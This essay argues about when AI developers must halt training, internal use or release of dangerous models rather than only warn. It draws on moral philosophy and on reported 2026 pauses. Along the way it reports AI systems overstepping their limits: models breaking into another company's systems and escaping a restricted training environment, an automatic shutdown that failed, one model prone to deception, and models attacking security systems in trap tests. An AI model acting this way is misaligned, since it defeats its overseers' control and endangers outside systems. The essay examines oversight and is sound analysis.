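# When preventing harm requires halting a dangerous AI system rather than warning about it

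## Warning, halting and the duties at stake

Suppose that a developer, meaning a company that trains and releases advanced AI models, believes its next model may cause grave harm. It can warn the public, users or governments so that they can act on the danger. It can halt, which means stopping or suspending the activity that creates the danger, such as training the model, using it inside the company or releasing it. It can also do both. Unlike a seismologist, who can warn of an earthquake but not prevent it, a developer can stop its own training run, so people may fairly ask whether it has done enough by only giving a warning.

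Leaders and staff at AI developers now publicly ask for a slowdown. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards, and scaling means training with ever more computing power.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published three days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than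 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). These statements don't prove that the danger is real, but someone who believes that an activity may kill people has to take that belief into account when deciding whether to continue. OpenAI has stressed, according to Fortune (2026), that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

### From pretraining to release

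Developers build a model in stages, and someone can stop the work at each of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the usual order. Workers first collect and clean the training data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A model is a network of numerical connections, or weights. When it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it slightly more accurate. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular task. The cleanest way to halt is never to begin pretraining, though a developer can also stop a run partway through.

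In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on narrower material, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They typically alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. A bad test result is a natural occasion for a halt because it concerns a model that already exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, however, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, and from giving models more computing power while they run, rather than from making models larger. A developer that suspended only pretraining could therefore still end up with a more capable system.

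Next, engineers connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, or tools that let it browse the web and carry out long tasks as an agent. The developer then deploys the model, making it available either to the public or inside the company. Outsiders know little about internal deployment. When a developer releases a model to the public, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later withdraw. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall the copies. After release, developers continue to monitor and update the system, often with further training.

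These stages overlap. One company may be selling one model, testing its successor and pretraining the model after that, so a demand that it "stop" is incomplete unless it names the activity. Harm can also occur before release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in early 2025 that powerful AI differs in this respect from cars, for which crash tests before sale make sense because the main danger is to the customer. The risks described in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* include thieves stealing the weights, employees secretly misusing the model, and agents pursuing unintended goals while the company is still training them or using them internally.

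### The duty to rescue

The best-known argument about what people owe to strangers in danger comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offered a weaker principle, which he thought sufficient for the famine, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

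Singer thought most people had missed two consequences of this. The first is that distance doesn't matter in itself, so a refugee thousands of miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. The second is that the number of other people who could help doesn't matter in itself either. If several bystanders are watching the child drown and doing nothing, the walker is just as obliged to go in. Other people's help matters only because it changes how much remains to be done, so someone who learns that a relief fund already has nearly all it needs owes only what is still missing.

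The two versions of the principle differ greatly in what excuses a developer from halting. Suppose that a halt would delay a model that could speed up medical research. On the strong version, the delay excuses the developer only if it would be about as bad as the harm that the halt would prevent. On the weaker version, any morally significant loss is an excuse, and a developer can nearly always find one. Pachocki, for instance, thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI in other hands. That is at least the right kind of consideration to weigh. Lost profit is a much weaker one, since Singer did not count even the pleasure of new clothes as morally significant.

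Plenty of people find Singer's principle too demanding, since it would have well-off people give away much of what they own. Hardly anyone denies that one should save the child in the pond. A more modest duty to rescue is enough here, one that requires preventing serious harm to others when one can reasonably be asked to bear the burden of doing so. This leaves open how much sacrifice is reasonable. The duty is also stated without reference to how the child came to be in the water.

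### The duty not to harm

If Singer's walker had pushed the child in, most people would say that he had broken a different duty, the duty not to cause harm or impose unjustified risk. The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the chain of events that leads to the injury. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out, a person does harm by starting such a chain or by keeping one going that would otherwise have stopped. A person merely allows harm by failing to stop the chain or by removing something that would have blocked it. Philosophers dispute whether removing a barrier merely allows harm, since someone who pulls away the net from under a falling man seems very much to have killed him.

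Most moral views outside consequentialism, the family of theories on which only outcomes decide what is right, treat the duty not to harm as stricter than the duty to prevent harm, meaning that it takes more to justify a breach. Frances Kamm imagines a driver who is rushing five people to hospital for an antidote and will be too late unless she drives over one healthy person in the road. She is not permitted to do it, even though the five will die. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland say that morality can require people to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid merely allowing it. A sacrifice that would excuse a bystander from attempting a rescue may not excuse an attacker from stopping her own attack.

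Foot explained this by arguing that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to assistance. Warren Quinn tried to explain why they are stronger. He argued that if others may injure you whenever they stand to gain more than you stand to lose, your body doesn't really belong to you but to the community. Fiona Woollard extends the argument to rescue: your body and possessions would not be yours either if you had to give them up whenever a stranger needed them, so people need some freedom not to help as well as protection from harm. This argument is attractive because one idea accounts for both the strictness of the duty not to harm and the limits on the duty to rescue. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, regards the difference between what we do and what we merely allow as central to how we understand our own agency.

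James Rachels thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm makes no moral difference. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replies that the distinction concerns what can justify an act, and neither man has any justification. Two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind of act is usually easier to justify. This seems right, so the bathtub cases do little to settle whether the duty not to do harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it.

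Rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing harm would not obviously help a developer. If allowing harm is as bad as doing it, the duty to rescue becomes far more demanding. Consequentialism would permit the developer to cause some harm when this prevents more, but that argument depends on how accurately the developer can forecast both harms.

### Imposing a risk

A developer usually knows or suspects only that its model might hurt someone. Imposing a risk on someone means acting in a way that raises their chance of suffering harm, and this can wrong them even if they are never injured. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. He pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. Nearly everyone agrees that the man has wronged the sleeper, even though the sleeper never finds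 out.

It is hard to turn this verdict into a rule. Making toast also carries a minute chance of a fire that kills the neighbours, and nobody has a right that others give up toast. A rule could count only risks above a certain threshold, but Smith shows that this fails in two ways. First, suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is then one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the man's conduct is still outrageous. Second, a threshold can miss risks spread over many people. Someone who dumps a toxic chemical in a pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river instead, he gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. Each of those risks may fall below the threshold, yet if they are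 independent, the chance that at least one person comes to harm is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or nearly two in three. A developer whose model reaches millions of people likewise spreads risk across a large population.

The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats freedom from such risks as a right that other considerations can override, and identifies the difficulty as deciding when they do. Reciprocity is part of an answer. Drivers endanger one another, and each accepts this in exchange for being able to drive. Exposing others to a risk may therefore be justified if the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits them. It is not clear that AI development meets this test. Most of the people at risk impose nothing comparable on developers, so the case has to rest on the benefits they receive. Those benefits would have to be very large if Hubinger's estimate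 of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone is anywhere near correct. By comparison, a revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 percent chance of killing one person. Hubinger's estimate covers AI as a whole, however, and not any one company's model.

### Three questions that people run together

A person discharges a duty by doing enough that they owe nothing more under it. They can do this without succeeding. The walker who wades in at once but reaches the child too late has discharged his duty to rescue. A person can also discharge a duty while leaving some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after a precaution. But doing something useful is not enough in itself. A borrower who owes £500 and pays back £50 has done part of what she ought to do, but she still owes £450. She also cannot settle a debt to one friend by paying another.

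Public arguments about developers involve three separate questions: whether a developer that sees a danger must warn people about it, whether it must halt, and whether warning makes up for not halting. The answers can differ. A developer whose model carries a small, manageable risk may have to tell its users but have no duty to halt. One that abandons a dangerous project before anybody faces the danger may have little left to warn about.

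The duty to warn is the least contested of these matters. METR holds that the public deserves to know what a developer is doing about the risks it imposes, though some details should stay private for a time, much as security researchers withhold details of a software flaw until it is fixed. With a duty to warn largely taken for granted, the discussion below is about when a developer must halt and whether a warning can make up for failing to halt.

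"Make up for" has two meanings here. A warning might reduce the danger so far that no duty to halt remains, or it might leave that duty in place and merely make the failure less bad. If the man with the toxic chemical tells everyone downstream before he empties it into the river, he may have removed most of the danger, provided they can all easily drink from another supply until the water clears. If the river is their only water, they still have to drink the contaminated water, even though he has been honest with them.

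## What a developer can halt and which harms that prevents

A developer can halt one of its activities and continue the others, and each kind of halt prevents some harms but not others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model that is unusually good at hacking, lists two ways the model could cause harm: malicious people may use it, or it may take harmful actions that nobody authorised. METR's list also included theft of the weights and secret misuse by employees.

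### Delaying pretraining

While a developer delays pretraining its next model, nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of that model, because it doesn't exist yet. The delay does nothing about the company's existing models, which staff can keep running, selling and improving through post-training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from pretraining, inference (running trained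 models) and reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The delay applies only to pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, but moving people off reinforcement learning may slow some of the other work too.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, and its customers keep the models they already use. Some press reports were less precise. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, described a delay of the model itself. But post-training and testing come between pretraining and release, so a six-week delay at the start doesn't mean the release will be exactly six weeks late. Calling pretraining "paused" is also inaccurate, because the run had not begun.

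### Suspending a training run

During reinforcement learning a model may run code and use tools, so the training itself can do harm. Suspending the run prevents that harm and keeps the model from becoming more capable. However, the most recently saved weights still exist, and someone could steal or use them.

OpenAI suspended training twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes the first pause. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. On 1 September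 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the pause that began in late September as OpenAI's second in three months. OpenAI announced it on 25 September and said on 23 October that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The time between the two announcements was about four weeks, twice the length of the summer's main pause.

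Condon linked the September decision to OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report instead attributed the decision to a research model that had gained unauthorised internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Lotz (2026) gives the same cause in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The incident report is better evidence of why OpenAI stopped, though embarrassment over the government websites may have influenced the timing.

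A developer must also be able to carry out a decision to stop. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A company that plans to continue until it sees trouble, and then stop, must include failed shutdowns in its residual risk.

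Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

### Stopping internal use

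A developer can use a model internally as a programmer or research assistant long before releasing it to customers. If the developer stops this internal use, the model's agents can no longer cause accidents inside the company, and employees without direct access to the weights can no longer misuse it. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July incident, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in it. Thieves could still steal a deactivated model's weights from the company's servers unless the developer deleted every copy.

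OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use, including evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. Its August measures had been more selective. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could restart. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which was sensible because halting that research could prolong the danger.

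Anthropic's other new measure is much narrower. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz describes the rule as experimental, and Amodei regards it as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A hidden fault in a new model could affect its successors if the model helps to write their code or prepare their training. During the wait, staff have some time to find the fault first. The wait does not prevent theft of the model or harm from its other internal uses.

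### Restricting access

A developer can release a model only to selected users. This prevents much of the misuse that would follow a general release and can give defenders a head start. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before widening access for defensive work.

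Semafor compared this with Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Claude Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, and that Anthropic's head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Neither release was a pause in training.

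Axios' August headline about Astra caused a similar confusion by reporting a slower release. OpenAI had paused internal work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and the release date was still unclear. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both the development and the release. The development delay reduced the danger to outsiders from OpenAI's own experiments, while the release delay kept the model from customers.

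Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and planned the full launch for 9 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, then took part in the July break-in. Restricting customer access could not have prevented the break-in, because it began in an internal test. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the public version's safeguards, which were stronger than those on the model its researchers were using, would have prevented it.

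### Withholding release

Withholding release altogether protects the public from misuse of the model and customers from its mistakes, but not from theft of the model or accidents during internal use. It also removes some of the commercial reason for running a dangerous model, although a company may still find it useful for research.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) relays the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit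 of a task. OpenAI continued to release other models. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna had come out earlier that month, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by November.

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. That is about four times the minimum length of the present pretraining delay, but Anthropic was delaying the release of a model it had already trained, which somebody could have stolen or misused during the wait.

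### Withdrawing a model or closing the company

Withdrawing a model after release prevents further use but cannot undo what people have already done with it. A user who found a flaw in a bank's software with the model's help still knows about the flaw after the model is gone. Withdrawal achieves very little once the developer has published the weights. Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that OpenAI delayed publishing a model's weights because it wanted more safety tests before taking a step it could not reverse.

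Closing the company would end the harms that depend on its own work, provided it also destroyed the weights. If a buyer acquired them, the danger would remain. Closure would not recover copies that had already been stolen, and former employees could take their skills to competitors. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI companies that cannot control their systems should shut down.

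Amodei accepts a version of this. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition is hard to meet, since a developer might believe that its next model is unsafe and still believe that safe AI is possible. In that case, a smaller halt would be enough. Amodei also argues that Anthropic reduces overall risk because competitors copy its safety practices, so closing the company would lose that benefit. That argument depends on how competitors actually behave.

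### The 2026 cases compared

The table gives the main cases. The verification entries list who could have checked that the halt took place, which is different from checking whether it made anything safer.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming, or change made | Who could verify it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: restricted release of Claude Mythos | General release | Use by selected customers | The model's capabilities | Safer version came out in June | A more conservative version | Customers could see who had access | Semafor, Axios |
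| OpenAI: pause reported 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller training runs and evaluations, under stricter controls | July break-in; evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Better isolation and monitoring; stronger evidence of alignment | OpenAI; outside groups examined the July incident | OpenAI, Nolan |
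| Anthropic: summer pause | Training of unreleased models | Work outside the paused training | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Automatic blocking of suspicious actions; tighter access | Anthropic; METR was to review the incidents | Nolan |
| OpenAI: September pause | Training, evaluations and tool use with the most capable models | Work outside that scope | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | About four weeks between announcements | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing | OpenAI | TechSpot, Reuters |
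| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Release of that model | Release of other models | Poor results on alignment tests | Permanent for that model | None; OpenAI cancelled the launch | Anyone could see that it was not on sale; only OpenAI knew about internal use | Ray, Jackson |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Start of pretraining for the next model | Other research; sale of current models | No incident; a higher internal standard | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic; embedded evaluators, if their access extends to this | Rojas, Amodei |
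| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later models | Other uses of the model | Completion of training | 14 days for each such model | The 14 days pass | As for the pretraining delay | Lotz |

The halts that would prevent the most harm are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but training runs happen in data centres that few people can enter. When OpenAI described its August pause, TechSpot complained that the company had not said when the slowdown began or when it would end. OpenAI later said when it had restarted its largest run, but the public had only the company's word for both the pause and the restart date. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm a halt if Anthropic lets them see the relevant records and publish their findings.

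### Costly steps or small ones

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on that post, Roger Dearnaley argued that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and cited the transfer of researchers to safety. OpenAI has also complained of "great cost" and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation into the July incident at between $4 million and $15 million. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*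 (Ortutay, 2026). For companies of this size, lost time probably matters more than the computing bill.

Others thought the steps were too small. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of both companies that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. To him, serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety standard that Anthropic hopes competitors will copy is itself "woefully inadequate". If he is right, meeting it in January would not make the next model safe.

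Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* responded to the decision on GPT-6.1 with both praise and impatience. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called it one small step and asked governments for enforceable rules. Jackson also credited OpenAI for the decision but worried that a private company had made it. That worry is reasonable because a company can change its own rules, as Anthropic did in February when it weakened an earlier commitment to pause.

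How much a developer gives up by halting a system is partly a separate question from how much harm the halt prevents. The size of the sacrifice affects how much one can reasonably ask of a developer, and a company that accepts a large one gives some evidence of sincerity. But a halt that requires a large sacrifice can prevent no harm, while disconnecting a training system from the internet might take an afternoon and prevent a great deal.

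### When a delay counts as a halt

Any delay halts the work while it lasts. But a delay that only postpones harm doesn't fulfill a duty to prevent it, so the danger must be lower when the work resumes.

Suppose that a training run has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If the developer waits six weeks and then does the run unchanged, the chance is still 2 percent, and the delay has only postponed the danger. If the developer uses the time to halve the risk, it prevents an average of one accident per hundred such runs. A delay prevents harm only to the extent that going ahead later is less risky than going ahead now. This comparison has to use the run that the developer actually carries out later. If the developer halves the risk of the original run but then trains a more capable model that is twice as dangerous, the chance of an accident is back at 2 percent.

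Some risks build up week by week, such as the risk that an agent working inside the company causes an accident. If staff were going to use a model for a year and then replace it, suspending it for a month permanently removes a twelfth of that exposure, provided they don't extend its use to compensate. People other than the developer can also reduce the danger. If businesses fix their software while only they have access to a new model, its general release becomes safer even though the model has not changed.

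OpenAI's August pause has a mixed record by this test. In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. These figures compare two models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the pause. There is more direct evidence from 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a model got out of a restricted training environment. The August work had evidently not made containment reliable. It may have improved detection, since the alert came well within OpenAI's August target of 30 minutes.

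The September pause led to more definite changes. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with further alignment work. When it resumed training and internal use in October, it had barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That makes a repeat of the September incident less likely, so this pause is more likely to have prevented harm rather than just postponed it. It would not stop thieves or dishonest employees, and OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

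Withholding GPT-6.1 prevented whatever harm its release would have caused. How much safer this made the public depends on the models OpenAI released instead. Barez pointed out that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. If a successor passed those tests only because of such training, the cancellation would have postponed the danger by a few weeks.

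Nobody can yet apply the test to Anthropic's pretraining delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. This is the right kind of condition because it depends on results, not on the date. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and it has commercial reasons to be satisfied. Outsiders could judge that progress if Anthropic published what had changed since November and let the embedded evaluators say whether they agreed. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, so it prevents harm only if staff examine the model during that time and keep it out of further research if they find something wrong.

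## What a warning does for the people warned

When a developer warns people about a dangerous AI system instead of halting it, the danger usually remains and they have to protect themselves. Someone who ignores a clear warning and gets hurt seems to have a weaker complaint than someone who was never warned, but whether a warning weakens a person's complaint depends largely on what the person could do in response.

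### The hazardous-waste case

*The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) gives the standard example. A town's officials must move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses before it seeps into the water supply. Digging it up will release dangerous chemicals into the air. The officials choose a remote site for the waste, put high fences and warning signs around both sites, wet the material down, carry it in covered trucks and do the work when few people are about. Some chemicals will still escape and can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who breathe them in directly, but anyone who stays indoors and away from the dig will be safe. The officials warn residents through newspapers, mailings, radio, television and loudspeaker vans.

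Two people still come to harm. One man never hears the news and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but is curious about the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect of them, so neither victim has a valid complaint, though the reasons seem to differ. The man has none because there is a limit to the trouble and expense that officials must go to to reach everybody. The woman seems to have none because she knew the risk and took it, whatever further protection would have cost. If that explanation is sound, it is convenient for anyone who issues warnings, since they would not have to show that doing more was too expensive.

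### The Forfeiture View

On what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, a person who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid a harm gives up her complaint about it. The old Latin maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong," expresses the same idea. The view does not imply that the woman deserves lung damage for being foolish. Scanlon imagines a third resident, who has an outdoor project she values greatly and perhaps not many years left to finish it. She considers the danger carefully and decides to work outside. Her decision may be sensible, but on the Forfeiture View she has given up her complaint just as the fence-climber has.

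Much of what people think about consent fits this view. For example, a climber may sign a waiver accepting the risks of a gym's climbing wall, except for injuries caused by the gym's negligence. But *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) describes a case that consent can't explain. A gym is closing, and its owners notify members that anything left in the lockers after 1 April will go to charity. One member means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet, forgets, and loses them. He never decided to give them up, but the owners have done nothing wrong, because he had the choice to collect them.

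### The Value of Choice view

Scanlon's own account, the Value of Choice view, starts from people's reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. The simplest reason is instrumental, because a diner who orders his own meal is more likely to get something he enjoys. A choice can also express something about the chooser, as when a husband picks an anniversary present himself. And people may resent losing a choice that others have, because this suggests they aren't competent to make it. Nobody wants an opportunity to breathe toxic chemicals, however, so in the waste case Scanlon relies on the instrumental reason. The warnings are valuable because they make injury less likely, as the fences and covered trucks do.

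A warning is therefore one protection among several. The officials owe residents a good enough position to avoid the harm. Residents who have that have no complaint about the result, whether or not they consciously decided to take a risk. The fence-climber was in such a position because she had a choice that most people would have used well. The man on his walk didn't know there was a choice to make, so he was not in that position. He has no complaint only because the officials made a reasonable effort to tell him.

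Scanlon prefers this view partly because people know that they make mistakes. As a contractualist, he thinks an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. A person could reasonably reject a principle that frees others from having to prevent any harm she could have avoided, because she knows she will sometimes choose badly even with all the facts and can reasonably ask for some protection against her own errors.

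He also describes a resident who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go past. If the officials did enough to warn and protect him, he seems to have no more of a complaint than the fence-climber, although he never decided to run the risk. A voluntary choice also doesn't show that others did enough beforehand for the person who made it. Suppose the officials had left the waste uncovered in the main street with a sign beside it. A resident who walked past on her way to work would have known the danger, but she could fairly object to having to risk her lungs to keep her job.

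On the Forfeiture View, anyone who relies on a warning need only show that the injured person knew the risk and could have avoided it. On the Value of Choice view, they must also show that people were well placed to avoid it. Even then, they may have further duties to the injured person. Scanlon doesn't think that the fence-climber loses any claim she has to rescue or medical treatment merely by climbing the fence.

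### Curious and Walker

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve uses Scanlon's two victims to test both views. He calls the fence-climber Curious and the man on his walk Walker, and supposes that the officials must choose between two information campaigns. Inform Everyone reaches every resident with a standard message. The message arouses Curious's interest, so she visits the site and develops severe, incurable emphysema. Vivid Warning uses more expensive leaflets and announcements, with images that persuade even Curious to stay at home, but it reaches fewer people and misses Walker, who goes for his daily stroll and suffers equally severe damage. The officials can predict that each campaign will have one victim, but not who it will be.

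Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone, because Curious would have a chance to avoid the harm and Walker would not. He cites several surveys in which people tended to prioritize preventing unavoidable harms, though they were also generally willing to spend significant sums to prevent avoidable ones.

The Value of Choice view does not easily explain this preference. If the point of a warning is to make injury less likely, then the standard message was worth nothing to Curious, who would have been better off if she had never heard it. Scanlon answers that the officials should judge a warning by its value to people in general, partly because it would be burdensome to take account of everyone's individual needs and circumstances. Voorhoeve replies that the officials need to know only how a population responds to different warnings, not anything about particular residents. Governments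 already use such information, and some have replaced the written warnings on cigarette packets with pictures because of it.

The Forfeiture View gives the expected answer, since Curious would give up her complaint and Walker would keep his. Voorhoeve also thinks the view withstands Scanlon's criticisms. The forgetful resident shows only that people can lose a complaint through negligence as well as choice. Scanlon also argued that a long-term contract shouldn't bind a fourteen-year-old who signs it without guidance, even though the child could have refused. A defender of the view can reply that it covers only people with an adult's experience and self-control.

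Voorhoeve rejects the Forfeiture View because of what it implies about a further policy, Low Emissions. Under this policy, the officials dig under a cover, so anyone outside will suffer at worst a week-long cough. The cover is expensive, and the officials can no longer afford to warn everyone. Walker misses the warning and gets the cough. Curious hears it and stays at home, because the cover leaves nothing to see. Compared with Inform Everyone, Low Emissions spares Curious an incurable disease and gives Walker a cough. Yet the Forfeiture View favours Inform Everyone, because Curious could not complain of her emphysema and Walker could complain of his cough, and this is very hard to accept. Low Emissions also shows that officials may do better to spend money on reducing the hazard than on warning everyone about it.

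On Voorhoeve's own account, the Potential Value of Opportunities view, how we judge a person's situation depends on whether she can make an informed and capable choice. If she can, we consider the outcomes open to her and how strongly she is inclined to choose a bad one. If we can't reasonably expect her to avoid the harm, we consider only what happens to her. Under Inform Everyone, Curious has a real opportunity to stay healthy, which is better than Walker's unavoidable illness under Vivid Warning. But her strong temptation to visit the site makes that opportunity less valuable. Voorhoeve judges her situation worse than a week's cough, so he prefers Low Emissions to Inform Everyone. He offers no formula for how much a temptation counts, and close cases would still require judgment, but his account gets both comparisons right for understandable reasons.

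### Later replies

Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, argued that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism treats risk, not about the value of choice. Departing from his earlier work, he accepted that one should sometimes assess a risk by how it looks beforehand rather than by who turns out to suffer. The two assessments can differ greatly. For example, someone who dies in a traffic accident has lost more than driving ever gave him, though the risk may well have looked worth taking.

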